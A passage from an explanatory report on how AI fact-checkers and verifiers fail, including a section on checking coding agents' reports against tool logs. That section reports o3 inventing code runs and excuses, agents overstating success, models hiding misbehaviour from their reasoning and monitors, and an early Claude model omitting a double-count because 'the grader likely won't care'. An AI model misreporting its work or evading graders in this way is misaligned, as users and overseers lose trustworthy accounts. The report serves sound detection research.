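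Perplexity, which is built around search, also denied the capture. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes its statement that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". That date suggests Perplexity relied on information that was some weeks out of date. Every newspaper would report an invasion that ended with the capture of a president, so a lack of reports would normally be close to proof that it hadn't happened, but only if the sources run up to the present.

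WIRED asked about one event on one morning and used the free versions, so its test gives no error rate. But the mistake has also occurred elsewhere. After Mark Carney became prime minister of Canada in 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept saying that he wasn't until users had prompted it several times, rdnewsNOW reported. A verifier with the same fault would confidently flag an accurate news summary as false.

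Refusing to accept a surprising premise is often right. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) used 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, wrote from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russian forces had in fact shelled. Every chatbot given that question corrected the premise, and on average the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the false stories. But all 30 questions rested on falsehoods, so a chatbot that denied every surprising event could have got a perfect score. A fair test would also include surprising events that did happen, like the capture of Maduro.

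### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact's 2026 test comes close to an experiment on missing evidence, because the charity questioned chatbots before and after publishing its fact checks. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages.

A chatbot's error may mean only that no reliable page about the claim had been published yet. If one had, the chatbot may not have searched, its search may have missed the page, or it may have given more weight to pages that repeated the false claim.

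A chatbot's answer may improve after a fact check is published because other outlets debunked the same claim or the developer updated the model, rather than because of the fact check itself. NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating its audits weeks or months later will probably produce different answers, partly because new debunks appear.

Chatbots' answers also change when nobody has published anything new. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact describes asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They answered many of them reliably, but sometimes presented outdated information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, gives examples. On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham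 had succeeded him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct answer on some days (2025, when the women's team won the European title) and 2022 on others.

The changing answers about football suggest that the evidence was always available and the models used it only on some days, a problem that a developer can't fix by adding documents.

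Gemini's error about small boats has a different cause. Asked how many migrants had crossed the Channel in the first half of 2026, it subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to August 1. The result, 12,210, still included the arrivals on August 1. A verifier that searched for "12,210" would probably find nothing. In this case, that would be a good reason to doubt the number, because the government publishes these figures and a correct one would be easy to find.

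Full Fact also found that several models gave one answer as if it applied across the UK, although rules often differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A verifier could easily make the same mistake. If a user mentions living in Scotland but the verifier receives only the final claim, it may check the claim against English rules and approve it.

### Labels that merge "false" and "not found"

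EAVer has only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", so a claim that the search can't settle has to receive one of them. If the verifier follows the usual rule and withholds "supported", the claim about the ferry booking gets the same label as a claim that Paris is in Germany. Two labels are enough for ranking models, where an unsettled claim counts against every model in the same way, but too few for a reader who has to decide whether to delete a sentence or look for a source.

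Filing even a careful human fact check under a single label can erase the distinction between false and unverifiable claims. In March 2026 Full Fact checked videos in which the New York mayor, Zohran Mamdani, supposedly said that the UK had "lost its moral compass" and Starmer supposedly banned him from the country in response. Full Fact found no evidence that Mamdani had said this, and concluded that the claim about the ban was false. CIMPLE Explorer (2026), a database of fact checks developed at the French research centre EURECOM, stores both parts as one claim labelled "not verifiable", so a search for false claims would miss the one about the ban.

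Schemes with a separate verdict for unresolved claims avoid the most serious form of this problem. FEVER has a label for claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle, and AVeriTeC adds another for claims on which sources conflict. OpenAI's grader can answer "unsure". But these labels don't record why the evidence fell short. "Not enough evidence" could mean that the verifier searched ten good sources and found nothing, that it couldn't open the one page that mattered, or that it never searched. The probability that the claim is true is quite different in each case.

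A third verdict, such as "insufficient evidence," can also be less useful than calling a claim true or false. In September 2026 an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated online. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Copilot's answer was better than Grok's, but a definite verdict was probably possible, since ChatGPT and Gemini reached the right one.

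### What models do when the evidence is missing

Offering a third verdict helps only if the model notices that it lacks evidence, which models may often fail to do. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, compared chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 prompts about public services with official sources. The chatbots tried to answer every question and rarely admitted that they didn't know something, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

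When a verifier lacks context and isn't allowed to answer "not enough evidence", it either flags true claims or misses false ones, depending on the model. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on labeling claims as supported or refuted, first with no evidence and then with the relevant evidence sentences. The table gives the results on 4,000 claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset based on Wikipedia.

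| Model | Supported claims rejected, no evidence | Refuted claims accepted, no evidence | Accuracy, no evidence | Accuracy with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 33% | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 21% | 61% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 23% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 9% | 62% | 82% |

Without evidence, the models were almost equally accurate but made very different mistakes. The largest Llama model rejected two thirds of the supported claims. On HOVER, another dataset, Qwen2.5-7B instead accepted 62% of the refuted claims.

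The tendency varies even within a single model. Qwen3-8B accepted only 21% of the refuted claims in FEVEROUS. When Zheng and colleagues tested the same model without search or extra training, it accepted about 89% of the unsupported claims in long chatbot answers. The two tests used different instructions and different kinds of claims. A refuted claim in FEVEROUS conflicts with Wikipedia, while many of the unsupported claims in Zheng and colleagues' data were probably plausible details that a search had failed to confirm. A developer therefore can't use a verifier's score on one task to predict how it will treat missing evidence on another.

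### Superseded documents and incomplete records

A document that has been replaced can mislead a verifier. An answer may quote a contract or regulation accurately and still be wrong because the quoted version is no longer in force. Some companies therefore give the verifier a record of which document replaced which. These records are rarely complete, and a missing entry makes a replaced document look current.

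Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what judges do with an incomplete record. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the publisher keeps a reliable list of replacements. From 48 replacements they wrote questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this standard?" For each replacement there were four answers:

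- one that wrongly cites the replaced document
- one that correctly cites its successor
- one that cites the old document for a date before the successor existed, which is correct
- one that cites a different old document, which a newer one has amended but not replaced, so the answer is also correct

The last two answers identify judges that object to anything old. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Shah and colleagues removed from the abstracts every sentence that named the other document or announced the replacement, so the judges had to infer the replacement. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge explained that another document had replaced the cited one.

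With a correct record, the judges caught all or nearly all of the replaced citations. A simple lookup program would have done the same. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed the 24 affected documents as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
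| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did better without the record. In most missed cases, the judge approved the answer without comment. The drop also appeared when the researchers deleted a different half of the replacements.

The judges' results didn't recover when the false "in force" entries were changed to "no replacement recorded", which was true, so false information alone doesn't explain the poor results. The judges treated the lack of a recorded replacement as strong evidence that a document was still in force, which would be justified only if the record were nearly complete. Suppose a document has an even chance of having been replaced. If the record contains 95% of all replacements, finding no entry lowers that chance to about 5%. If the record contains only half of them, the chance is still 33%.

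Two changes did help: presenting the entry as an unverified note from an automated tagger, or warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. With either change, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, although Claude's gain could be due to chance. Gemma recovered at most 5 of 13. The judges also went back to wrongly flagging some documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced.

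Some judges may have detected the problem but had no way to report it. In a later run, Shah and colleagues let the judge report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, while the other judges rarely or never did. At least some models can therefore appear to misjudge a record because the developer gave them no way to report the conflict.

The results with documents only may overstate the judges' ability. A replacement usually repeats much of the old abstract and an amendment usually doesn't, so the judges may have been looking for resemblance instead of working out which document was valid. Every amended document that a judge wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one. The test also covers a single collection, uses abstracts instead of full texts, and includes only whole replacements. In law, a later act often changes one paragraph,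 which is probably harder to detect.

### More text is not always better

One response to missing context is to give the verifier everything available. Bernardelle and colleagues tested the drawbacks of this approach. They hid the relevant evidence in unrelated filler, a Wikipedia passage about llamas, and varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. They also placed the evidence at 11 different positions, from the beginning of the text to the end.

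Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, and it was higher when the evidence was near the beginning or the end than when it was in between. For Qwen2.5-7B on FEVEROUS, these were the results:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 62% |
| The claim and the evidence, no filler | 82% |
| Evidence at the start of the text, worst length | 69% |
| Evidence in the middle, worst length | 52% |

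When the evidence was in the middle of the longest text, the model did worse than it had with no evidence, and hardly better than chance. Someone who inspected only the input would conclude that the verifier had all the context it needed, because the relevant passage was there.

The effect varied between models. Qwen3-32B was the steadiest, and its average accuracy at every position stayed above its accuracy with no evidence. Both Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000, so accuracy didn't fall steadily with length. Newer and larger models may well cope better with 16,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. But the irrelevant text was about llamas, which is probably easier to ignore than search results on the same subject as the claim, with similar names and dates.

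Selecting the evidence well seems to matter more than supplying a lot of it. A test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also supports selection. But if whoever selects the evidence leaves out the decisive document, the verifier still lacks the context it needs.

### What can be done about missing context

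The easiest remedy is to put dates in the prompt: today's date, the verifier's knowledge cutoff, and the publication date of every document. A verifier told that it is January 2026 and that its training data ends months earlier has a reason to search before it denies an event. The judges in the RFC test could use dates, since they approved nearly all the answers that cited an old document for a time when it was still current. An open model in an earlier pilot flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date, so dates don't help every model. Even with dates, the verifier still has to find the news, and there may be few reliable pages in the first hours after an event.

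The verifier needs the full transcript and any attachments to check claims about the conversation, such as "you told me earlier that you are bringing a bicycle". It needs the tool logs to check claims about what a model did with its tools. But full transcripts bring back the problem of length. A developer can reduce it by extracting the relevant passages and placing them at the start or end of the prompt, but the extraction step can miss a message needed to check the claim. Transcripts may also contain personal information that a company doesn't want to send to an outside verifier.

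Private records need a different solution. The ferry company could let the verifier query its booking system, or exclude payment claims from the check and mark them as unchecked. The second option is honest, but the customer still has to find out whether the payment went through.

A verifier should also list its queries, its sources, the date of the search, and any pages it couldn't open. "No support found in the company's 2026 timetable" is much more informative than "no support found", because a reader can judge how likely a true claim was to appear there. For a record of replacements, the verifier should also state what the record covers and when it was last updated. A program should compile this list from the search log, since a model writing it from memory could get it wrong.

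Such a list may still create too much trust. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a finding by Forum AI, a company that tests chatbots on news. The most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, so the finding needs confirmation.

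Finally, the verifier can abstain. NewsGuard's yearly audits of ten leading chatbots give some idea of how much abstaining helps. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. The share of answers that repeated false information rose from 18% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to chatbots searching the web and declining fewer prompts, which also made some answers more accurate.

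If every response was a refusal, a repeated falsehood or a debunk, debunks rose from 51% to 65% between the two audits. So when the refusals disappeared, the chatbots debunked 14 more false claims in every 100 and repeated 17 more. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a repeated falsehood is than a refusal. For a verifier, such a change would usually be for the worse, because a reader who sees a false claim marked "supported" has little reason to look further. The prompts and the models changed between the audits, so the comparison is rough.

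Abstaining also leaves the claim unsettled. Repeating the search a day later could help with a claim about yesterday's news, because more pages would exist by then, but it would find nothing more about the customer's payment.

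## Checking what a model says about its own work

Many language models now work as agents. They carry out a task by calling tools that open files, run commands or search the web, and then report what they did. Claims such as "I ran the tests" or "I read the file" have to be checked against the log of tool calls, where the software around the model records each call and its result, because a search engine can't find evidence for them.

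Readers often see only the model's report of its work. A chatbot may not show its tool calls, and an outside verifier that receives only the final answer can't tell a real test run from an invented one. Even developers who have the full log rarely read all of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

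### Matching claims to the log

Suppose that an agent repairs an online shop and sends the owner this invented report:

> I read the style guide and fixed the date bug in orders.py. I ran the tests, and all 14 passed. I did not change payments.py. Customers will now see the correct delivery date.

To check an agent's report on its own work, a language model first extracts the claims about what the agent did, what it left alone and what resulted. For each claim, a program or a second model looks for relevant log entries, then gives one of the usual three verdicts, here called confirmed, contradicted or unlogged.

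| Claim | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the style guide | No entry for that file | Unlogged |
| It edited orders.py | An edit to orders.py | Confirmed |
| It ran the tests | A test command | Confirmed |
| All 14 tests passed | "13 passed, 1 skipped" | Contradicted |
| It did not change payments.py | No edit to that file | Confirmed, if the log is complete |
| Customers will see the correct date | Nothing beyond the tests | Unlogged |

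A claim can be true even if the log has no matching entry. The software may have included the style guide in the agent's initial instructions, so the agent could read it without calling a tool. If it didn't, and the log records every file the agent opens, the claim is almost certainly false. Checking the claim about payments.py also requires a complete log, because a script the agent ran could have changed the file without creating a separate entry.

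An agent's own description of a tool call doesn't count as a log entry. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs a judge to look for code that only prints what a tool should do without calling it. The judge must also flag phrases such as "as we determined earlier" when the agent didn't determine this in any earlier step.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched reports to logs in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. If a claim named a file or command, a program searched for the first log entry that contained the name. For claims that the agent had not done something, the program accepted the claim if no entry involved the named file. A language model judged the claims that these rules couldn't handle and gave about 53% of the verdicts.

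That model was far too lenient. On 99 claims that a human coder also judged, it marked 66 as supported, while the coder marked 36. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the coder rejected. The two agreed on 55 claims, compared with about 45 expected by chance given how many claims each marked as supported. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of labels, since neither had a label for claims that the log neither confirmed nor contradicted. Even so, the researchers were right not to draw conclusions from this model's verdicts about how often agents make false claims.

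Matching claims to a log also can't reveal what a report leaves out. The reports in this study referred to only about one action in eleven. Most omissions are probably harmless, because readers don't need a list of every file an agent opened. But about 1,100 of the 356,000 logged actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder. If an agent deletes a folder and doesn't mention it, every claim in its report could still be confirmed. A verifier should therefore also check whether the report mentions the risky actions in the log.

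The study suggests one reason reports go wrong. Agents often state a plan before they start, and the further their actions departed from it, the more the final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. The report may therefore describe a skipped step as if it had happened.

### How often work reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used the same collection of sessions. They checked 435 reports by hand against the conversation and tool records that preceded them, and found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 162 (37%).

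The definition of an unfaithful claim includes both claims that the records contradict and claims that go further than the records justify, so 37% is not the share of reports that contain a falsehood. A claim didn't count as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. Most of the sessions come from Claude Code, so the rate may differ for other agents.

Yang and colleagues studied 395 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. For 56 of these, about one in seven, even a full log didn't establish the state of the work. Of the other 339, 69% overstated success. The rest misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that didn't apply, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Because the sample includes only faults that users noticed, it probably contains too few of the kind that users can't see.

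In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates tables and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. But the routine discarded every instruction it received, because each began with a comment. When the user restarted the server, the same errors came back, and the agent found the cause only after the user challenged its report. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

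Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the preceding records and a guide to the kinds of fault they had found. On 419 of the hand-labelled reports, it reached a macro-F1 of 93%. The same model scored about 80% when they simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. This is much more encouraging than the result for the lenient judge, which received only a list of actions that might match. But the same team wrote the guide and labelled the reports, so the score partly measures how well the detector applies that team's idea of an overstatement, which another group might define differently.

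### The invented actions of o3

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have done things it could not have done. The researchers had given the model no tool for running code, so they could tell without a log that its claims to have run code were false. They found early cases in their own conversations with the model. They then had another language model try to draw out such claims in many more conversations, and used software to search and group the transcripts.

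Most often, o3 falsely claimed to have run Python code. Sometimes it added that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer. It also invented explanations when users challenged it. In one conversation, it gave a large number and said it had tested the number and found it to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake, then claimed it had lost the original number because it had closed the program.

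In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported unfinished tasks as complete, and invented past experiences. It suggested that training can teach such behaviour. If a grader can't tell a convincing false report from finished work, the model earns the same reward for both.

### Tests that provoke false reports

To train GPT-5 against this, OpenAI gave the model tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting so. Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that wasn't there. In other tasks, OpenAI switched off a tool or made it return errors, or removed an image that the question referred to. It then tested gpt-5-thinking and o3 in similar situations and measured how often a response misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions:

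| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle the model can't remove | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing task with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
| Question about a missing image | 9% | 87% |

OpenAI calls these figures "deception rates", but its definition doesn't require intention to deceive. OpenAI also chose the tasks because earlier models had done badly on them, so the figures don't measure how often either model misreports its work in ordinary use.

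Some of the improvement may be specific to the situations used in training. On AbstentionBench, which other researchers built from unanswerable and badly posed questions, gpt-5-thinking declined to answer in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. That is a much smaller gain, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported two tests of this kind for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One used coding tasks and counted final messages that misled the user about completed actions, access to tools, checks or work still running in the background. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. The other gave the models a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted final messages that didn't mention the missing tool. Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. Both comparisons are for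 the models' highest reasoning effort.

OpenAI again selected the coding tasks to provoke the fault. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to prevent such behaviour. The ratios don't show how common the fault is, because rates of 40% and 10% differ by the same factor as 0.4% and 0.1%.

A simulation based on real work gives a better idea of everyday behaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and Sol each continue from the same point. A monitoring model raised a low-severity flag on 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical low-severity cases, but the flags also cover other misbehaviour, so the share of runs flagged for false reports is smaller. Another model wrote the tools' responses during the simulation, so the log was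 partly invented.

### Answering without making the check

Some models give a definite answer without making an available check. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this with small artificial tables. Each table listed five candidates, and the model had to say whether exactly one met a rule, such as having "YES" in every field. One field that could affect the answer was marked as not supplied. The instructions said this meant unknown, not false, and allowed the model one tool call to look up the value.

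A program could detect an unsupported answer without knowing the missing value. It tried every value the field could take, and if these led to different correct answers, the model needed to look up the value. A model that named a candidate without doing so had made an unsupported claim, even if the candidate was correct.

In a setup with Qwen3-32B, 33 of 512 first responses (6.4%) ended with such a claim. The model made the lookup in 469 of the others. Bronder then restored each of the 33 conversations to the moment after the claim and continued it in three ways, with tool replies that differed by a single character:

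| Reply from the tool | Result |
|---|---|
| The missing value rules out the model's answer | The model withdrew all 33 claims |
| The missing value supports the model's answer | The model kept all 33 answers |
| No value | The model changed none of the 33 claims |

So the extra turn made no difference by itself. The model corrected its claims only when the reply contained the missing evidence.

In an earlier run with 64 cases, the model made 21 unsupported claims. Eleven of them were right by luck, so a test of accuracy would have missed them. When a program supplied the missing value, the model corrected all ten wrong claims and kept the 11 correct ones, which now had support.

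Bronder, an independent researcher, used only two kinds of artificial task and one local setup of each model, so the results apply to a narrow setting. The other model, Google's Gemma 4, made the lookup in all 512 first responses, which left nothing to repair. That doesn't show that Gemma models always check, partly because Bronder used the sampling settings chosen for Qwen. Even with Qwen, the fault was erratic, and 29 of the 31 prompts that produced it did so on only one of two attempts. The experiment also tested only whether the model would withdraw a claim, not whether it would adopt a new one that the evidence supported.

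### Accurate reports of flawed work

A report can match its log and still mislead. Suppose an agent runs a program that averages temperature readings and correctly reports the result as 11 degrees. If the program counts every broken sensor as zero, the average is wrong, even though the log shows that the program ran and returned 11.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model points out flaws in data or code without being asked. The model has to analyse a dataset using a small code base. Either the data contain a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code mishandles the data, for example by replacing broken measurements with zero. Opus 5 pointed out the problem in every case, and Anthropic puts it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5. However, the flaws were obvious and all three models passed easily, so the test can't show which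 of them would notice a subtle flaw.

Another test measures whether a model stops investigating too early. In simulated scenarios, the model has to find out why a computing job is failing, and confusing evidence points to a machine that is in fact healthy. A thorough investigation would show this, but a model that stops early might take the machine out of service. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the right conclusion on every problem, though other recent Claude models came close.

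The right decision in every problem was to leave the machine alone, so a model that never acted would also get full marks. The older Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5, and Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.7's greater reluctance to act, not to more careful investigation. Adding some problems in which the machine was faulty would distinguish careful investigation from reluctance to act.

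Anthropic also looked for false reports in about 3,200 simulated investigations of each model. A judge scored how often the model claimed that unfinished work was complete, misrepresented files or tool outputs, or failed to disclose its own careless actions. Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, or better. It was much better at disclosing its careless actions, sometimes to the point of confessing to faults over-dramatically.

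### Invention, honest error and overstatement

An agent that reports an action it never took has invented it, as o3 did when it claimed to have run code. An agent that takes "13 passed, 1 skipped" to mean that all 14 tests passed has misread a real result. An agent that fixes one bug, passes the tests and says that customers will see the correct date has claimed more than it established.

With a complete log, a verifier can catch invented actions, because they have no entries, and many misreported results, by comparing each claim with the recorded output. Overstatement is harder to detect because all the actions in the report are real, and the verifier has to judge how much they prove. A program that searches for file names can't make that judgment. This matters because overstated success was by far the most common fault that Yang and colleagues found.

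The log doesn't show whether an error was honest. An agent that misread the test output would leave the same entries as one that deliberately hid the skipped test. OpenAI likewise found that, for some subtle kinds of misbehaviour, monitors that see only a model's actions and outputs can't easily tell honest mistakes from strategic ones.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether its account of its work is true, but not reliably. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. In an example from Anthropic, an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its reasoning, it planned to include both and note the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without the note. A tool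 that translates the model's activations into short descriptions produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Such translations are uncertain evidence of what a model was doing, and few outside verifiers could obtain them.

A log can show that a coding agent opened a file, but not whether the model understood it. A log entry for a project's style guide proves only that the software sent the model some text from the file. The tool might have cut off a long file after the first few pages, or the model might have ignored a rule in the middle. If the new code breaks that rule, the owner has good reason to doubt that the agent used the guide. Following the rule doesn't prove that the agent understood the guide, since it may simply have written in a common style. A rule that nobody would follow by chance, such as an unusual naming scheme, is a better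 test.

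## What is done with a flagged claim

Once a verifier has flagged a claim, a developer can delete it, rewrite it, show readers a warning or use the verdict to train the model. Suppose an answer contains the false claim that Marie Curie won her 1911 Nobel Prize for building mobile X-ray units. Deleting the sentence removes the error but also the correct date. Rewriting it keeps the date and can supply the right reason, her discovery of radium and polonium. A warning lets readers decide whether to trust the claim. Training on the verdict leaves this answer unchanged but may improve later ones.

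### Deleting claims below a threshold

A program that deletes doubtful claims needs a cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed conformal filtering, which uses labelled examples to choose one, so that a filtered answer has a known chance of containing no errors. It works as follows:

1. Collect answers to questions like the ones the system will face, and split them into claims.
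2. Give each claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many of them included the claim.
3. Have people label each claim as true or not.
4. Work out a calibration score for each answer, which is the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims.
5. Choose one of these calibration scores as the cut-off for new answers. Delete every claim below it, and have a model join the remaining claims into a text.

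Suppose an answer contains four claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the claim at 0.6 is false. Removing it requires a cut-off just above 0.6, and this cut-off is the answer's calibration score. It also removes the true claim at 0.3. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible calibration score, because no claim needs to be removed.

With *n* calibration answers and a tolerated error rate *α*, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest calibration score, where

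*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error target, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

This works because the new answer has a calibration score too, although it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. In 90 cases out of 100, it is no higher than the 90th smallest of those 99 scores. In those cases, the cut-off is high enough for the new answer, and every claim that remains is true.

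This argument holds even if the confidence scores are random, but the program would then have to delete many more true claims to reach the same target.

#### What the guarantee covers

The 10% refers to whole answers, so on average at most one filtered answer in ten should contain an error. A system could meet this target by making no errors about famous people and getting something wrong in a third of its answers about obscure people, as long as those answers were rare enough.

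The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration answers. A cut-off set using 99 answers would typically have a real success rate within about three points of 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time and found that the success rate had a standard deviation of about nine points, though some of that spread must come from testing on only 25 answers.

The labels determine what counts as an error. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and accepted the first two. Their guarantee therefore counts unverifiable claims as errors, along with false ones, but not opinions. It also assumes that the model that joins the remaining claims adds nothing to them.

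The guarantee, like Badshah and colleagues' limit on a judge's errors, holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones and the same model writes the answers. A cut-off set on biographies of well-known people will probably be too low for obscure people, because the model makes more mistakes about them. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested the method on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, and found that it was not robust to such shifts or to distracting material. The paper also found that small entailment classifiers gave more useful confidence scores than language models, with far less computation.

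#### How much of the answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. About a quarter of the biographies were free of errors before filtering. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it produced a similar gain and removed only a tenth of the claims.

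In one example, GPT-4 described four people called John Estes, and the filtered answer kept only a blues guitarist and his dates. A reader looking for one of the others would not learn that the name was ambiguous.

Deletion can also break an argument. If a program removes the second step of a calculation, the third may be correct but no longer follow from the steps that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

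In September 2026, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the method to systems that search several times before answering. Their system ran up to three searches, using what it had found to write the next query, and collected up to ten documents from each. It then scored each claim *c* in the answer to a question *x* by

*R*(*c*) = the highest value of sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*) over all retrieved documents *d*

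where "sim" measures how close two texts are in meaning. A claim scores well if some document is similar to both the question and the claim. This is a weak test of support. "Its main span was the longest in the world until 1981" is almost the same sentence as one that says 1964, so a page giving the correct year would probably raise the score of both.

Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions from each of three sets, with 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Before filtering, between 56% and 76% of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the questions. With a 95% target, the figure was between 96% and 97%. But an empty answer contains no unsupported claim, so it counts as a success. The table shows what was left:

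| Model and questions | Answers not empty, 90% target | Claims kept, 90% target | Answers not empty, 95% target | Claims kept, 95% target | Non-empty answers fully supported, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 61% | 32% | 22% | 8% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 67% | 41% | 32% | 15% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 63% | 41% | 51% | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 52% | 28% | 11% | 5% | 78% |
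| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 32% | 20% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 78% | 60% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the filter deleted nine in ten answers entirely, and more than a quarter of the remaining answers still contained an unsupported claim. A program that ignored the scores and released one in nine answers at random would also meet the 95% target in every row. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, it would release about as many answers as the filter did for GPT-4o-mini, with no claims removed. On TriviaQA, the filter did far better than such a program would.

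The small calibration set explains part of the loss. With 30 answers and a 95% target, *k* is ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the cut-off is the highest calibration score. One unsupported claim with a very high score then determines how much the program deletes from every answer. A larger set would help, but similarity would still be a poor guide to whether a claim is supported. The labels are also uncertain, because the same model wrote the answers and judged their claims.

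In October, Rehman and Yeh (2026) reported the same trade-off in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* for agents that decide when to stop searching, including one based on GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model. Stricter targets made the remaining text more reliable but left fewer claims and more empty answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* proposes that researchers also report how many answers are not empty and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a system with a 95% success rate is very good or hardly ever answers.

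### Rewriting a claim to fit the evidence

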